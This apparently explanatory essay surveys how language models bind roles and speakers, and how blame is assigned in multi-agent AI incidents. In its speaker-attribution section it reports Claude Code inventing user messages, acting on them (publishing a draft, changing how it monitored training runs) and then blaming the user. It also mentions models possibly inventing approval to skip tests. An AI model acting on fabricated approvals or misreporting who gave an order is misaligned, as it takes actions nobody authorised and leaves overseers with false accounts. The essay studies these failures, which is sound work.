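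Qwen3-32B barely beat chance. Much larger open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, also made regular mistakes, and Bogdan and Lindsey describe the open-weight group as near chance. The proprietary models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 struggled as well. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, succeeded most consistently, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

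Two control conditions help to locate the problem:

- Separated: "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models were almost perfect.
- Flipped: "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." Models did much better than on the original sentences, though this version still has two people and one object.

In the flipped sentence, the model can store "prepares food" at "Alice" and "consumes food" at "Bob". Results are better for this sentence, which suggests that the number of participants isn't the main difficulty. Unfamiliar wording may also add to the difficulty, since few people write sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". It is unknown how the two best models handle such sentences. They may hold two bindings at one word or spread them over neighbouring words, such as "food" and the full stop after it.

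The test also didn't let models reason before answering. A model that can do so will often rewrite the awkward sentence as two simple ones, which removes the difficulty. Whoever writes the incident report can do the same with a sentence like "The Planner proposed and the Worker ran the deletion", which is safer as two sentences.

### Wrong answers with the right binding inside

The prior-entity slot shows that a model can contain a fact without using it. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured how often this happens when a model gets a binding wrong. Each text paired eight nouns with eight action words, called obligations, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about the task for one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs every time, so a model could not rely on what it had already learned.

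They tested 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters, and trained a probe on each to recover the correct obligation from the hidden state at the end of the question. On the questions a model got wrong, its probe was right 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight obligations at random. The average covers 14 models because the other two made too few errors to include.

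The probe recovered 65% of the errors in OPT-1.3B but did no better than chance in the weakest models. Among the 14 models, those that were better at the task tended to have more errors that the probe could recover.

A probe might score above chance just by detecting which obligations were in the text, or which came last. To rule that out, the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. On average, the probe gave the named noun's obligation about half the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Its accuracy ranged from 11% to 98% depending on the model.

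Next they tried to repair the errors by steering. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector to the hidden state that pointed away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. They never used the correct answer itself. In this experiment, which had six pairs and a longer stretch of filler, accuracy rose by 0.168 on average across eight models. The gains were uneven:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
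|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% |

Random vectors of the same size fixed few errors, so the direction matters. Steering also made 3% to 36% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right.

These results cover only small models, one artificial task and one-word answers. On the original eight pairs, Qwen2.5-14B was already right 98% of the time, and a strong current model would probably make few errors on such a short list. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't have.

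Two of the same researchers, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), have since warned in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* against concluding that the model had the right answer and lost it in the last step. In that step, a model turns its hidden state into a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. They give an example with two possible answers, A and B. A always scores 0, while B scores −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model therefore picks A every time, even though B's score shows which answer is correct.

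On errors from the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a classifier trained on the hidden state showed no clear difference from one trained on the scores. The information may well reach the scores but be outweighed there. "Held but not used" still describes these errors fairly, but it doesn't specify where the computation goes wrong.

### When the facts change

The pairs in these lists stay fixed, but accident files record many changes, such as someone renaming a table, revoking a permission or handing a task to another AI agent. In *Legible Failures*, the probe's accuracy on errors fell to about chance when a later line of the text overwrote a pair. In the follow-up, which included a task about objects moving between boxes, probes recovered an object's original location 54 to 87% of the time and its current location at most 29% of the time.

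Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, offer an explanation. They gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. At the end of the text, probes on CodeLlama-13B could identify the contents of the box named in the question (nearly 90%, against 50% by chance), but were poor at locating all the objects mentioned in the text (under 30%, against about 12% by chance). The model evidently collects the relevant facts only when the question arrives, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar pattern when objects were swapped. Their Gemma and Llama models kept the original pairings and applied the swap only when they had to answer.

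Removal was especially fragile. The model marks the object as removed, largely regardless of which box it was removed from. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause specific mistakes and wrote texts to provoke them. In one, the hat is in Box 3 and an instruction says to remove the hat from Box 0, which doesn't contain one. CodeLlama-13B left out the hat in 84% of cases when asked what Box 3 contains, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and the instruction removed one of them, the models wrongly left out the other pill in 56% and 27% of cases, respectively. Erasing the "removed" mark from the hidden state restored the missing object in most of these failures.

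Suppose the log records an administrator revoking the Reviewer's permission to delete tables, while the Worker keeps the same permission. A model with this habit might conclude that the Worker couldn't have deleted anything. This extrapolates from an experiment that used boxes, not permissions, and required models to answer without reasoning first, but an investigator could easily test for this mistake.

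### Missing information and unused information

When a model answers with the wrong name, an investigator can't tell why from the answer alone. The right name may have been missing from the model's input, the model may have read it without forming a usable binding, or it may have formed the binding but answered with something else. The first case calls for supplying the missing name, the second for stating the existing information more clearly, and the third for getting the model to use the binding it already has.

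Babu and Indukuri (2026) group these cases together in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing Alex when there are two Alexes, or deleting an old launch plan when there are several. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but when they had to act without asking questions, they acted on the wrong person, document or meeting in 24 to 26% of runs.

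Some instructions didn't make clear which target the user meant, so any action counted as an error. Better memory for which details belong to whom wouldn't help there, and the AI agent has to ask. In the calendar tasks, the data did identify the right meeting, but the AI agents still picked the wrong one in at least 90% of runs. When the agents were allowed to hold back if in doubt, they never acted on the wrong target, but they completed only 26 to 32% of the tasks, down from about 75%. The researchers used few tasks and built them around ambiguity, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work.

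The Worker deleted a customer's orders because it didn't know what the table held and hadn't looked inside. The Planner had told it that the table held test data, so it could have made the same mistake even if it had remembered every name in the conversation.

If a model holds a binding but doesn't use it, the simplest remedy is to repeat the binding in the prompt. Ravulapalli and colleagues inserted the pair that the probe had recovered just before the question. Accuracy rose by 0.205 on average across six models, while inserting a wrong pair in the same format lowered it by 0.096. The exception was a model that already scored 94%, which got slightly worse. As a rough equivalent, someone without a probe could ask the model to quote the line about who ran the command before the model names anyone.

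Steering has worked less well elsewhere. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B that ranked a random hazardous medical case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's own written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The two percentages measure different things, so their difference is only a rough measure of the gap, but the internal methods in that study failed to close it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar failure on medical questions, and found that a probe's confidence did not predict whether steering would help. Ravulapalli and colleagues chose a new direction for every question, which may explain their greater success, though they did not try their method on the medical tasks.

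*Decodable but Not Corrected* proposes a more modest use for a probe, deciding when the model should decline to answer. This seems safer for questions of blame. If the probe points to the Worker but the model's answer names the Reviewer, a person should re-examine the case. In *Legible Failures*, this kind of disagreement predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did. But it had no clear advantage over a measure of how widely the model spread its probability across the possible answers, which can be calculated without a probe.

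## Who said it

An investigator needs to know who gave an instruction as well as what it asked for. Suppose the file on the deleted table contains the line "Remove the orders table as well." If the user typed it, the AI agents carried out an order, and the main question about them is whether they should have objected. If the Planner wrote it, the user had asked only for a clean-up of test records. Although the command and the damage are the same in both cases, an observer who worked through Malle and colleagues' questions would blame the user far more in the first, because only then did the user choose the table.

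Speaker attribution means deciding who produced a given piece of text. A language model receives the user's requests, its own earlier answers and the results of its tool calls joined into one long text, so it needs some sign of who wrote what.

### What the labels settle

Chat roles are supposed to show who said what. Software adds special markers where each labeled piece of text begins and ends. The model writes only under the "assistant" label. When the model produces the marker that ends its turn, the software stops it and waits for the next input.

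A message's label also affects how much authority Claude gives it. According to *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, Claude treats a "user" message as coming from the end user and a "system" message as coming from the operator, who runs the application. If the two conflict, the operator's instruction takes precedence.

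But a label doesn't always identify the author:

| Label | Text that can appear under it | Author |
|---|---|---|
| user | a typed request | the user |
| user | the result of a tool call | a program |
| user | a project's file of standing instructions | whoever wrote the file |
| assistant | a sample answer | a developer |
| system | a request typed while Claude was busy | the user |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It takes standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Brown (2026) points out in *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code* that this file reaches the model as a user message, even if a colleague wrote it months ago. Developers can also write some of the model's side of a conversation. Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that earlier "assistant" turns need not come from Claude.

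For a long time, developers had no good way to label notices from the software itself. To add one mid-conversation, they had to edit the instructions at the very beginning or put the notice under "user". Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28, 2026, was the first model to accept a "system" message mid-conversation, according to LiteLLM's *bedrock invoke prompt caching incident*. Anthropic now advises developers using two of its newer models never to put such a notice in the same block of text as the user's words.

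### "That was your message"

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to run a preview of an unfinished article and list the five worst errors. Claude found five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then followed its own instruction and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked about it, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" and offered to fix the errors (Dwyer, 2026, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*).

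Anyone who read only that reply would conclude that Dwyer had ordered the publication. Dwyer had turned off the permission requests that normally interrupt Claude Code, and describes working this way as dangerous. That makes Dwyer partly responsible for what the software could do, but not for the order to deploy. Claude had published the article and was wrong only about who had asked for it, so the reply differs from a false account of completed work.

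In a second case, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, giving thanks, mentioning a good price and promising to check the remaining routes by hand.

Dwyer collected more examples in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, it asked whether to save its progress and then treated its own question as the user's approval.

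Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, saw something similar while Claude Code was working unattended. Young's *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes sessions in which Claude Code repeatedly checked on the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with the word "Human" and then acted on it. Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it was monitoring the training, and it followed them. Young saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

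A commenter on Young's post gave another example. Claude had asked whether to save its changes to the project's history. Before the commenter replied, a notice arrived that a subagent had finished an experiment. The words "Yes, please commit" then appeared, with a detailed request to update a file. The commenter interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. Claude agreed that the message only looked like it came from the user, and promised to ignore it.

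Claude's explanations are weak evidence in both cases. It blamed Dwyer for a message it had written itself. It conceded to the commenter, who had already told it the answer, but still didn't identify itself as the author.

These reports are anecdotes, and none gives a rate. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not for months. He suspects that people notice it only when the invented message permits something harmful, in which case many harmless cases could go unreported. But the problem may also be rare, since a few striking cases among a very large number of sessions would be enough to produce these blog posts.

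### The software or the model

In April, Dwyer blamed Claude Code, the software around the model, for labeling text that the model wrote for itself as "user". On this theory, the model read the label correctly, which would explain why it was so sure that Dwyer had given the order.

Software does make mistakes of this kind. In its release notes for June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if a person had typed them. After the fix, these messages could no longer approve a pending action in "auto mode". Those messages came from outside the model, though, while "Please deploy" apparently came from the model itself.

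The other explanation is that the labels were right and the model misread them, or that it continued the conversation after it should have stopped. After Dwyer's second article, readers reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, which is unrelated to Claude Code. Dwyer added these doubts to the article and noted a possible pattern in which the problem seems to appear when a conversation nears the maximum length the model can handle.

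A model trained on conversations can write the user's side. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tests whether models can anticipate a user's reaction by having them continue under the user's label after an answer. Normally the software stops a model before it starts the user's turn. But if the model writes "Human" as ordinary text instead of the special marker that opens that turn, the software might not stop it.

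The timing of the commenter's case also fits a fault in the model. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, Claude models are trained on conversations in which user and assistant take turns. Claude had just asked a question, and a notice from a subagent arrived where the user's answer would normally be, so the model may have made up the missing answer. The style of that answer could then have made it convincing. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models can infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when the text is labeled as someone else's.

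In July 2026, Anthropic changed these notices to state explicitly that no human input has occurred, so that Claude Code doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The release note doesn't identify the cause or mention Dwyer's or Young's cases. But a reminder to the model would be an odd fix for a wrong label alone, which suggests that Anthropic had seen models invent approvals.

Both faults can occur together. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, another programming tool, reported that the words "I choose B" had appeared in Chinese without anyone typing them. The model was Claude Opus 4.7. In the discussion, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed that their software had wrongly told the model to continue after complete answers, and that the model was copying labels from its input into its output, where they looked like real user messages.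 They later reported that the first problem had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the second.

An investigator with the original record can often tell whether the software or the model made the mistake. If the invented order is stored under "user", the software put it there. If it is stored under "assistant", the label is correct and the model treated its own words as someone else's. In the commenter's case, the screen showed the same symbol before "Yes, please commit" as before Claude's other messages, and a different one before the commenter's own text. This suggests that the model made the mistake, although the screen may not match what the model received.

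Another commenter on Young's post raised the more worrying possibility that a model could invent a user who allows it to skip a test, in order to cheat and obey at the same time. The reported cases are too few to show that models do this on purpose, and a simple error in continuing the text explains them just as well.

Agents can also present a user's idea as their own. *XYEval* (2026) gave AI agents tasks that contained misleading advice from the user, then had a language model search the transcripts for claims based on that advice. Phrases that claimed an idea for the agent, such as "I think", more than doubled when the advice was misleading. An agent may write "I think" after checking a suggestion and agreeing with it, so the phrase doesn't prove that the agent lost track of the source. But someone who reads only "My proposed fix" will blame the agent for the user's idea.

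### How models mark their own turns

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most earlier work on identifying the source of AI text relied on external methods such as watermarks. Two experiments from October 2026 instead tested whether models themselves keep track of who wrote what.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied 25 models with downloadable weights. They placed each of 150 short, neutral texts under the labels "assistant", "user" and "system" in turn. The wording stayed the same, so any difference in the model's activity had to come from the label and its formatting.

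They then measured the distances between the three hidden states for each text. If *A*, *U* and *S* stand for the assistant, user and system versions, the ratio for the assistant version is

*R* = distance(*U*, *S*) / average of distance(*A*, *U*) and distance(*A*, *S*)

*R* is small when the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user and system labels. They counted a layer as marking the model's own turns if the assistant's ratio was the smallest for at least 80% of the texts set aside for testing. A model passed if it had such a layer after the first third of its layers.

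They also asked each model directly whether it, the user or the system had written the text. They used a lenient standard, counting a model as recognizing its own turns if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those turns than for either the user's text or the system's.

| | Recognized its own turns | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marked them internally | 7 models | 6 models |
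| Did not mark them | 0 models | 12 models |

If marking and recognition were unrelated, the probability of all seven models falling in the top row would be only 0.004. The six models in the top right cell had the information but didn't use it to answer the question. The other twelve apparently never formed the distinction, so rewording the question probably wouldn't help them.

Li and colleagues next altered the mark in six of the models. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the activity for "assistant" and "user" differed most, and swapped in the other label's values along them. When they removed the mark from a model's own turn, the model answered "you" at most 7% of the time. When they added it to a user's message, every model became more likely to claim the message, though the size of the effect varied greatly. The models could still report the last number in the text,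 so the change hadn't stopped them from reading it.

The mark also affected what models did when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer would choose the secret number. A model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message and make a guess if it didn't. In models that could play reliably, the edits shifted this choice in the expected direction. Similarly, a model that loses track of who wrote "Please deploy" could act on the message without ever saying who it thinks wrote it.

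A model's ability to recognize its own turns can depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty space for reasoning before each of the model's turns. The model normally answered "you" about those turns with a probability of 0.79, but this fell to 0.10 when the space was left out, though the model did better if it could reason before answering. A software update that cleans up the formatting of old messages could therefore make it harder for a model to recognize them as its own.

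The researchers wrote all the texts, so the experiment tested whether models recognize the turns labeled as theirs rather than their own writing. This is still the ability that matters in Dwyer's case if the software correctly labeled the order to deploy. The study didn't include Claude, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it has such a mark because its weights aren't public. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark develops when models are trained as AI agents, since Qwen3.8-27B has one and two earlier models with the same architecture don't. They haven't tested this.

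### Reading another model's memory

AI agents usually exchange text, which can at least be labeled with the sender's name. Some newer systems let one model read another's key-value cache, the numbers a model stores for text it has already processed. *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) tested whether the receiving model could still distinguish its own cached memories from the other model's.

Xu gave two copies of a model private cards about choosing a delivery service. One card might tell the partner to look for the fastest delivery, while the other told the receiver to look for the most reliable. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the receiver read the partner's cache along with its own. At each attention head, this combined what the head would have read from the two memories:

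result = own + β × (partner − own)

Here β is the partner's share of the attention, between 0 and 1. In the main experiment, the two memories had equal weight and each model went through 600 versions of the task.

The receiver gave the correct surcharge in every answer, so it had received the partner's information. But when Xu asked the receiver which priority it had been assigned at the start, it named the partner's in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model did this without the link. A receiver that ignored ownership completely would be expected to name the partner's priority half the time, because each priority belonged to the receiver in as many tasks as it belonged to the partner. When the partner's memory counted double, the figures rose to 95.8% and 85.1%.

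The partner's card had the partner's name on it, but this barely helped. Rewriting the card in the third person, to describe what "Participant Lambda" had to do, also made little difference.

The position of the memory mattered more. A cache records where each word stood in the text. At first, the partner's memory had the same positions as the receiver's own, as if two pages lay on top of each other. Xu then moved it to the positions just before the receiver's text without changing any of the words:

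| Share of answers naming the partner's priority | Same positions | Moved in front |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, asked what it was assigned | 49.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama, asked what it was assigned | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen, asked what it is using now | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama, asked what it is using now | 49.5% | 5.8% |

After the move, Llama nearly always reported using its own priority, but it still often claimed that it had originally been assigned the partner's. Someone investigating a bad decision would get a reasonable account of the model's aim but a false account of its instructions.

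Moving the memory made the partner's priority less prominent without attaching it to the partner, even in Qwen, which had improved. When asked about the partner, Qwen named the partner's priority in 12.8% of answers, down from 17.3%, and Llama fell from 41.0% to 31.5%. A receiver that had sorted the two priorities correctly would have named it more often. Both models also gave more answers that belonged to a bystander mentioned on both cards.

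Xu also asked the receiver whether someone else's memory had been inserted into its own. When the partner's memory was given double weight, Qwen said yes in 96.1% of answers. It said yes almost as often (93.9%) when the inserted memory was a copy of its own, so it could detect that something had been added but not whose memory it was.

The two models were small, their tasks were artificial, and Xu built the link for the experiment. Claude Code's subagents normally exchange text, so the results don't explain Dwyer's or Young's cases. The results matter for systems where agents with different users share caches. An assistant negotiating for a buyer could adopt the seller's priorities and sincerely report them as the buyer's instructions.

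Ordinary text worked much better. When the partner sent a short written message signed with its name, neither model ever mistook the partner's priority for its own. Without the signature, Qwen made this mistake in 14.6% of answers and Llama still never did. Xu recommends using signed text wherever this mistake would matter, and keeping a record outside the model of where each shared cache came from. For the line about the orders table, the equivalent is a log of what the user typed, which the software keeps where the AI agents can't alter it.

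## Cause, responsibility and the argument that roles come first

A trustworthy log can show that the Planner chose the table, the Reviewer approved the command and the Worker ran it, but not which of these acts caused the loss of the customer's orders, or to what degree. Philosophers call the cause of a particular event an actual cause, as in "the Planner's instruction caused this loss". A general claim such as "vague instructions cause accidents" is about a kind of event instead.

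### The but-for test and where it fails

Under the usual legal test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote of a cause in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

The test works well enough on the deleted table. If any one of the Planner's instruction, the Reviewer's approval or the Worker's command had been missing, the orders would still exist, so all three acts are causes. The user's request is also a cause, because without it nobody would have touched the database, but that doesn't mean the user is to blame.

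The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so by the test neither caused it. Similarly, suppose two Reviewers approved the deletion when the system needed only one approval. If either had refused, the table would still have been deleted, so by the same test neither Reviewer caused the deletion.

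The but-for test also fails when one cause produces the harm before another can, which philosophers call preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suppose likewise that the Planner gives the same instruction to two Workers, A and B. Worker A's command deletes the table, and Worker B's arrives just afterwards, when there is nothing left to delete. If A had done nothing, B would have deleted the table, so A's command fails the but-for test even though it caused the deletion.

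Judging each party as if the other had not acted is only a partial repair. It gives the right answer for the two Reviewers, but it also makes Worker B a cause of the loss, even though B's command had no effect.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more careful repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. The simplified version works like this:

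1. List the relevant events as variables, with the value 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't.
2. Write an equation for how each variable depends on the others.
3. Change the suspected cause and recalculate the outcome. While doing so, you may hold any other variables at the values they actually had, but you may not give them new ones.
4. If the outcome disappears, and changing only part of the suspected cause would not have been enough, you have found an actual cause.

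The last condition keeps out irrelevant details. Without it, "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of the fire.

For the two Workers, let *A* and *B* mean that each sent its command, and let *A*ₕ and *B*ₕ mean that the command actually deleted the table. The equations are:

*A*ₕ = *A*

*B*ₕ = *B* and not *A*ₕ

Loss = *A*ₕ or *B*ₕ

In the actual case, both Workers sent the command, *A*ₕ was 1, and *B*ₕ was 0. Setting *A* to 0 while holding *B*ₕ at its actual value of 0 prevents the loss, so Worker A's command was a cause. If *B* is set to 0 instead, Worker A still deletes the table, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that, so Worker B's command was not a cause.

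Halpern defends holding *B*ₕ at 0 even though B's command would have worked if A's had not. He argues that people reason this way themselves. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't.

Withdrawing one of the two Reviewers' approvals would not save the table, but withdrawing both would. The two approvals together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. Under the older versions of the definition, each approval was a cause by itself.

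Lawyers have their own fix, the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Halpern objects that the test doesn't clearly define "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea and a person who drinks it still look sufficient for a death, so the test seems to count Claire's act as a cause of Pamela's death.

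The result can depend on which variables the investigator includes. If *A*ₕ and *B*ₕ are left out, the two Workers look alike and no calculation can tell them apart. Halpern compares this to a trial over which of two people fired a fatal shot, where the side the bullet entered may be what distinguishes them.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, built this problem into simulated accidents in a robot facility. They created pairs of incidents with identical message records. In one incident of each pair, either of two commands was enough to cause the harm, while in the other, a lockout stopped one command from taking effect. A method that reads only the messages must give both the same verdict, so it gets one right and the other wrong.

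### Degrees of responsibility

By these definitions, an act is either a cause or part of one, or it isn't. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a scale. Their example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Every voter helped cause the victory, but each seems less responsible than in a 6–5 win, where a single changed vote would have reversed the result. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

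responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this act. An act that is not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election *k* is 0, so each winning voter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

Approvals work the same way. If *n* Reviewers approve and the system needs *m* approvals, then *n* − *m* of them must change their minds before any remaining approval becomes decisive. Each Reviewer therefore scores 1/(*n* − *m* + 1):

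| Reviewers who approve | Approvals the system needs | Score for each Reviewer | Score for the Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Worker always scores 1, because the table would have survived if it had not run the command.

These numbers need not add up to 1. In the original accident the Planner, the Reviewer and the Worker each score 1, for a total of 3. A company could also halve its Reviewer's score by hiring a second one who approves everything, without making anyone more careful. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American courts often refuse to reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility just because there was another. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

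The case of the two Workers shows that the score depends heavily on which situations we are willing to imagine. Worker A scores 1 if we allow a situation in which Worker B sends its command and the command fails for no apparent reason. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to imagine instead that B never sent the command, which counts as one change and gives A a score of 1/2.

The formula is a fairly good description of how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites experiments in which the formula predicted people's judgments better than a simple counterfactual model did.

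### Degrees of blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility that a party should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. For each situation *s* that the party considered possible, multiply its probability by the party's responsibility in that situation, then add the results:

blame = Σ P(*s*) × responsibility in *s*

They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

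Suppose that in the deleted-table case, the Planner had seen that someone changed the table that morning, and thought there was a 30% chance that it held live orders. The Reviewer, who knew less, put the chance at 10%, and the Worker, who had only the Planner's description, put it at 2%. Each would have a responsibility of 1 if the table held live orders and 0 if it held test data, since there would then be no orders to lose. Their degrees of blame are therefore 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, although their actual responsibility is the same. The user, who asked only for the removal of test records, has a degree of blame close to 0.

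The result depends on which beliefs one uses. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame for a patient's death when judged by their own beliefs, but may have a great deal when judged by what a competent doctor would have believed. The same is true of the Reviewer. Its job was to look inside the table, and doing so would have made it certain about the orders, so its blame is 1 when judged by what it should have believed. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice open, and note that different legal theories use what a party believed, should have believed, or believed afterwards.

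They also deliberately leave out intention and the alternatives open to the party. A Worker that hoped to destroy the customer's orders would get the same score as one that hoped the table was empty, as long as both thought the chance of destroying orders was 2%.

### What a role swap does to the scores

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies these definitions to teams. A team plan lists the tasks, puts them in order and assigns each one to a party. The researchers turn the plan into equations and calculate who was responsible when it failed. In their example, one contractor lays cables and then another surfaces the road. If the cables are laid but nobody surfaces the road, the surfacing contractor gets a responsibility score of 1 and the cable contractor gets 0. Swapping the two names in the assignment swaps the scores, so the contractor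 who laid the cables gets all the responsibility.

The effect in the deleted-table example is less predictable. Suppose a judge mixes up the roles when reading the file, and thinks the Worker chose the table and the Planner ran the command. The Planner and the Worker still score 1 each for responsibility, because the instruction and the command were both necessary. But their levels of blame are swapped, because the judge now thinks the Worker was the one who saw the warning signs.

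Responsibility can also change. Suppose a scheduled program had sent the same instruction, and either instruction would have been enough. Whichever AI agent gave the instruction would then score 1/2 for responsibility, while whichever agent ran the command would score 1.

| | Correct record | Planner and Worker swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, one instruction | Planner 1, Worker 1 | Planner 1, Worker 1 |
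| Responsibility, two instructions | Planner 1/2, Worker 1 | Planner 1, Worker 1/2 |
| Blame, one instruction | Planner 0.30, Worker 0.02 | Planner 0.02, Worker 0.30 |

A judge could therefore get every responsibility score right in the simplest case while having the roles backwards. Tests of a model's grasp of roles should use cases where swapping them changes the answer.

### The argument that roles come first

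The claim that a judge has to get the roles right before assigning blame rests on four premises:

- Blaming a party for a harm presupposes a causal tie between that party and what happened to someone.
- Judging that tie starts from a description that assigns acts to parties.
- A role swap makes the description wrong.
- Later steps in the reasoning cannot repair it.

As the table above shows, a role swap always makes the description wrong, unless the event was symmetrical ("the Planner and the Worker conferred"), but it doesn't always make the verdict wrong. The other premises also need some qualification.

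### Blame without causing the harm

People normally consider causation when they judge responsibility. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives its human raters a list of things to consider when they rate responsibility, starting with whether the party contributed to the outcome and then moving to alternatives, knowledge, control and duty.

Some legal rules seem not to require such a tie. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for damage caused by a defective product, however careful it was.

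But a claimant under strict liability still has to show that the product caused the damage, even though they don't have to prove fault. Vicarious liability does reach a party that may have caused nothing, but only through an employee who did. A court that confuses which of two delivery drivers hit the other will make the wrong company pay. Having to pay also doesn't imply blame. The company that runs the Worker may have to compensate the customer simply because it is the party best able to bear the cost.

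Billy's degree of responsibility for the bottle is 0, yet Chockler and Halpern think a court would probably hold him partly responsible. Halpern describes a similar case in which two companies pollute a river. One dumps 100 kilograms and the other 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The smaller polluter makes no difference, but it would typically count as a contributing cause in law.

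One way to keep the premise is to separate blame for the harm from blame for the conduct. Du and Chen's system does this and can report that a party broke a duty but that the breach changed nothing. Worker B would then be at fault for sending a reckless command, but not for the loss. Someone who thinks B is as guilty of the loss as A will reject this, and therefore the premise, but still has to know who sent each command.

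### Harm from doing nothing

Now suppose the system approves any deletion automatically unless the Reviewer objects within a minute, and the Reviewer never looks. Because the Reviewer did nothing, nothing in the log gives it the agent role, and a description that only assigns acts to parties would leave the Reviewer out.

Too many omissions also count as causes under the but-for test. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats Billy when he is ill. Any of them could have cured him, so by this test all 100 omissions caused his continued illness. Most people would blame only the doctor assigned to him.

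Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock deal with this by ranking situations by how normal they are. To show that something was a cause, one may compare what happened only with situations at least as normal. It would have been more normal for the assigned doctor to treat Billy and less normal for some other doctor to step in, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

The description therefore has to include who was supposed to do what, as well as who did what. Swapping roles can also misstate these duties. If "the Reviewer checks the Worker's commands" becomes "the Worker checks the Reviewer's commands", the duty to object moves from the Reviewer to the Worker.

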